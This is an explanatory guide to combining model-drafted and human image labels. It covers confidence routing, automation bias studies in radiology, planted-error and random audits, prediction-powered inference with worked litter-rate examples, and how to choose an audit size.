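Most projects can divide the labelling between a model and people. People can correct labels that the model has drafted, label only the images it is unsure of, or label a random sample to find out how often it is wrong. If a person needs 30 seconds to label an image from scratch and 10 seconds to check a draft, 10,000 images would take about 83 hours to label from scratch and about 28 hours to check.

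| Arrangement | Human time | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| People label every image | 83 hours | People's own mistakes |
| A model drafts every label and people correct the drafts | 28 hours | Wrong drafts that reviewers accept |
| People label the 1,000 images the model is least sure of | 8 hours | Mistakes the model makes with high confidence |
| People label a random 500 images | 4 hours | Nearly all the model's mistakes, though the project knows roughly how many there are |

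Drafts don't always save this much time. When people started from SAM 3's masks, for example, they saved only 4%.

Another arrangement comes from breast screening, where two radiologists often read each scan and a model can replace one of them, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes. In a labelling project, a model and a person would each label every image without seeing the other's answer, and a second person would settle the disagreements. This takes slightly longer than having one person label everything, but it misses only the errors that the person and the model share.

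### Sending uncertain images to people

Sending people the images a model is unsure about works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. But good calibration isn't enough. A model that reports 90% confidence for every image and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people find the 10% it got wrong.

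A more useful measure here is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random confidence scores and 1 when every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

Two common ways to get a confidence score from a vision-language model are to ask it for a number and to read the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. The second is possible with open models but not with every hosted one. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two on 100 photographs of food. Two small open models chose from four dishes for each photograph, in its original form and with each of six kinds of damage at three strengths.

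Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% under every condition, however accurate the model was. With strong glare, it got about 13 photographs wrong, and the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for word probabilities. With strong motion blur, the AUROCs were 0.57 and 0.96. Under many of the other conditions, including the undamaged photographs, the model made only one or two mistakes, too few for the comparison to mean much.

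In the darkest photographs, neither kind of confidence was much use. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but stated confidence stayed at 87% and the average word probability fell by only about six points. The other model, SmolVLM, also failed in the dark without becoming much less confident, and it hardly ever stated a usable confidence figure. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of each image before it reaches the model. A project could then send very dark photographs to people.

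Larger models may do better, but the evidence isn't encouraging. The models that miscounted the legs of altered animals, for example, were very confident in their answers. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang and Han, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence depended too little on its written reasoning. A model could repeatedly correct itself, arrive at a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training meant to improve calibration could make this worse. *VL-Calibration* (2026) examined wrong answers given with fairly high confidence and found that the most common cause was the model misperceiving something or reporting something that wasn't there.

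A project should therefore test the model's confidence on its own images. Suppose the model mislabels 500 of the 10,000 images. If its confidence is a good guide, 400 of those mistakes might be among the 1,000 images that go to people, leaving 100. If its confidence is useless, people would see only about 50 of the mistakes, leaving 450. To check which is closer to the truth, people can label 300 random images from the 9,000 that the model was confident about. They should find about three mistakes if its confidence is a good guide and about 15 if it is useless.

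Boxes need a separate confidence score for their position, because a detector can be sure that an object is a cyclist and still put the box in the wrong place. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 120 people correct a detector's boxes on driving images. In half of the conditions, the colour of each box showed how uncertain its edges were. Without the colours, people tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave the uncertain ones alone. With the colours, they adjusted more of the uncertain boxes, and the average overlap with the researchers' own boxes rose from 88.3% to 89.0%. They also took about 7% less time per image, though the evidence for this is weaker.

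Sorting images by confidence also changes what reviewers see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for reporting a cancer if a model sends them a list with an unusually high share of cancers. A moderator who sees only suspicious posts could be affected in the same way, so adding some ordinary posts to the queue may help.

### The pull of a suggestion

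People who check a draft tend to accept it even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

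| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience may protect people better from a model's mistakes on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. When a model wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%, although each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

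A model can also mislead people when it misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed. They also spent less time looking at these. Similarly, a reviewer on a labelling project who sees ten well-drawn boxes may not look for an eleventh object.

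Suggestions can still improve accuracy on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people's accuracy in reading X-rays rose by 13.4 percentage points after they saw correct feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. With effects of that size, feedback would help overall if it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points after incorrect feedback, it would have to be right more than about 42% of the time. But more of the remaining errors will come from the model, so they are more likely to follow a pattern.

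#### An experiment on image annotation

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students, as non-experts who might do labelling work, whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. The students answered, saw an AI model's answer with a heatmap of the areas it had relied on, and could then change their own answer. The researchers chose the images so that the model matched the dataset's original labels on only 35 of the 50.

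The model helped students when their answers were judged by the original labels. They changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same X-rays without seeing the original labels, and found 23 too borderline to classify. On the other 27, judged by the panel's labels, the students changed 61 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a net gain of only 1.5 points.

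Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from images that the panel thought had no clear answer. The model had learned from labels in the same dataset, so it drew the students towards that dataset's way of settling borderline cases. The panel's grades aren't necessarily better, since its members often disagreed. But a project that trains a model and tests its reviewers on labels from the same source may mistake agreement with that source for accuracy.

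#### Blind second labels

One way to measure how much a model's suggestions sway reviewers is to have other people label a random sample of the images without seeing the suggestions. If reviewers agree with the model on 95% of these images and the other labellers agree with it on only 85%, the suggestions have changed about one label in ten. Some of those changes will be improvements. To find out how many, someone who doesn't know where each label came from should decide which of the conflicting labels is right.

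The blind labellers must not see the suggestion at all. If only its source is hidden, as in Kisel and colleagues' second pass over the disputed ImageNet labels, people may still be drawn towards a plausible answer. Asking people to answer first doesn't remove this pull either. The knee X-ray students answered first and still changed some right answers to wrong ones.

#### Planted errors

A project can also plant wrong suggestions among those its reviewers check and count how many they correct. Suppose they correct 60 of 100 planted errors and 300 of the model's own mistakes. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the 300 are about 60% of the model's mistakes, and about 200 remain. The project must then remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

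The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that broke a definition in the instructions. If the project in the example had planted only easy errors and its reviewers had caught 82% of them, it would have estimated that 66 mistakes remained, but the number would be closer to 670 if the model's real mistakes were as hard to catch as the broken definitions.

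People do notice gross errors. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Yadnakudige Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 29 people reviewed a model's scores for how engaged students looked in videos. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that 90% became 10%, the reviewers made large corrections. Catching such obvious errors shows that they were paying some attention, but not that they would notice a score that was slightly too high.

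Beck and colleagues found that people rejected slightly fewer suggestions when they had to type in the right value, so a project could let reviewers reject a label with one click and have someone else correct it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no clear difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

### Correcting an estimate with an audit

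Some projects need a total or an average more than they need every label to be right. A city might want to know what share of its street photographs show litter. If a model labels all the photographs and people label a random sample, the city can use the sample to correct the model's figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. For a simple rate, the formula is:

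corrected rate = model's rate on all images − (false alarms − misses) ÷ audited images

Suppose the model flags litter in 12% of 10,000 photographs. In a separate random audit of 500, the model flags 62 and people flag 45. The model wrongly flags 25 photographs and misses 8 that contain litter, so its count is 17 too high, or 3.4% of the audit. Subtracting 3.4 percentage points from 12% gives a corrected rate of 8.6%.

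The margin of error has two parts, one for the audit and one for the larger collection:

margin = 1.96 × √(V<sub>error</sub> ÷ 500 + V<sub>model</sub> ÷ 10,000)

V<sub>error</sub> is the variance of the model's errors, counting a false alarm as 1, a miss as −1 and a correct label as 0. It is 33 ÷ 500 − 0.034², or about 0.065. V<sub>model</sub> is the variance of the model's labels, 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. These variances give a margin of 2.3 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone give a rate of 9%, with a margin of 2.5 points.

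The correction matters here because the uncorrected 12% is outside both ranges. But the model adds little precision. Without it, the city would need only about 80 more human labels to get a margin of 2.3 points. A better model would help far more. If it had five false alarms and four misses in the audit, the margin would be about 1.3 points, and the city would need a sample of more than 1,800 to match that with human labels alone.

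A bad enough model makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. With 30 false alarms and 20 misses, the margin would be 2.8 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model-based adjustment less weight when the model is less accurate. In the litter example, the model flagged 12.4% of the audit but only 12% of the full collection. Subtracting this 0.4-point difference from the human rate of 9% gives the same 8.6% as before. In this example, the best weight for the adjustment is about 0.55, which gives 8.8% with a margin of 1.9 points.

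These formulas assume that the model didn't learn from the audited images, because it would make fewer mistakes on those images than on the rest. If a team has only one small set of human labels for both training and auditing, it can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). The team divides the labels into parts, trains a model on all but one part, measures its errors on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. This gave more precise results than setting aside some of the labels for training only.

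The correction also assumes that the human labels are right and that the audit is a random sample of the same kind of images. It corrects only the overall rate, so the city would know how common litter is, but about 40% of the photographs flagged for litter would still be false alarms.

### How uncorrected labels change research conclusions

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on two image studies with known answers. One measured the share of galaxies with spiral arms, using volunteers' labels of telescope images. The other measured how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and labels largely from field visits. The researchers repeatedly kept a random subset of the human labels, hid the rest, and estimated the answer with a model's help.

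In both studies, treating the machine labels as correct gave a narrow range that did not contain the true value, so a researcher would have been confident in a wrong answer. The corrected ranges were reliable and narrower than those from human labels alone. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the correction and 449 without the model. Showing that the Amazon had lost any forest took 21 human labels with the correction and 35 without the model.

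Errors can also distort comparisons. Suppose litter appears in 10% of photographs from one district and 5% from another, and a model flags 80% of the photographs with litter and 5% of those without. It will flag 12.5% of photographs from the first district and 8.75% from the second, so a district with twice as much litter will appear to have only 1.4 times as much. If the model mistakes fallen leaves for litter, a district with more trees could look dirtier when it isn't. One correction for the whole city wouldn't fix this, so each district needs its own audit.

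In the knee X-ray study, changing the reference labels also changed a conclusion about the students. More extraverted students were less accurate when judged by the original labels, but this link disappeared when the same answers were judged by the panel's labels. Baltay and colleagues don't treat either result as a finding about personality, because the sample was small. But a researcher who had only the original labels could easily have published the link.

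### Training on machine labels again and again

Many projects train a new model on an old one's labels and then use the new model to label more images. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that errors can build up over repeated rounds, though their experiment didn't test this. If a detector misses half-hidden cyclists, the next one learns from its labels to ignore them. If each new model found 90% of the objects that the previous one had labelled, 59% would still be labelled after five rounds.

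The loss need not be this bad, because training evens out some scattered mistakes, and the data engines behind SAM and SAM 3 improved over several rounds as people corrected their output. The risk is greatest when no new human labels enter the process. Comparing the new model with the old one won't reveal the problem, since the new model was trained to reproduce the old one's labels. The project needs a human-labelled test set that it never uses for training, and new human labels for the kinds of images the model gets wrong on that test.

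### When to audit again

An audit measures how one model applies one rule to one collection of images. If only the model changes, the project can run the new version on the images already audited and compare its results with the existing human labels. If the rule changes, people have to label the audit images again. New training for reviewers can have a similar effect to a new rule, as Meta's estimates of nudity on Instagram showed.

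If the images change, the project needs a new random sample, even if the model works as before. Suppose a clean-up reduces the share of photographs with litter from 9% to 1%. The model in the example misses about 18% of litter and flags about 5.5% of clean streets, so it would now flag 6.3% of photographs. Subtracting the old correction of 3.4 points would give 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

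Images often change gradually, for instance as the seasons pass or people buy new phones. A small random audit every month would catch these changes sooner than a large one every few years.

### Choosing the size of an audit

The right size depends on how much errors cost and how much money the decision involves. The city can work it out as follows:

1. Put a price on each kind of error. Suppose a false alarm wastes $2 of an inspector's time, and missed litter costs $20 in complaints and later cleaning.
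2. Run a pilot audit of a few hundred random images, with blind labels. The audit of 500 found false alarms in 5% of images and misses in 1.6%, so errors cost an average of 0.05 × $2 + 0.016 × $20 = $0.42 per image.
3. Calculate the margin of error for this cost. The variance is 0.05 × 2² + 0.016 × 20² − 0.42², or about 6.4, and the margin is 1.96 × √(6.4 ÷ 500), or about $0.22. The true cost is therefore probably between $0.20 and $0.64 per image.
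4. Compare this range with the cost of human labelling, including the cost of human errors. If people cost $0.80 per image, the model is cheaper even at the top of the range, and the audit is already large enough.
5. If people cost $0.50, work out whether a larger audit is worth paying for. Reducing the margin to $0.08 would take about 3,850 images in total. If three people label each one for $1.50, the extra images would cost about $5,000. But if the model's errors really cost $0.64 per image, choosing it for 10,000 images would waste only $1,400, so the city should stop auditing and use the model. With a million images it could waste $140,000, and the larger audit would be worth the money.
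6. Concentrate any further auditing on the images where expensive errors could be. If false alarms cost $20 and misses $2, about five in six of the audited images should be ones that the model flagged. The city would then have to weight the results to match the full collection.
7. Set a separate limit for any error too serious to average with the others. If an audit of n random images finds no such error, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 images without a single such error.
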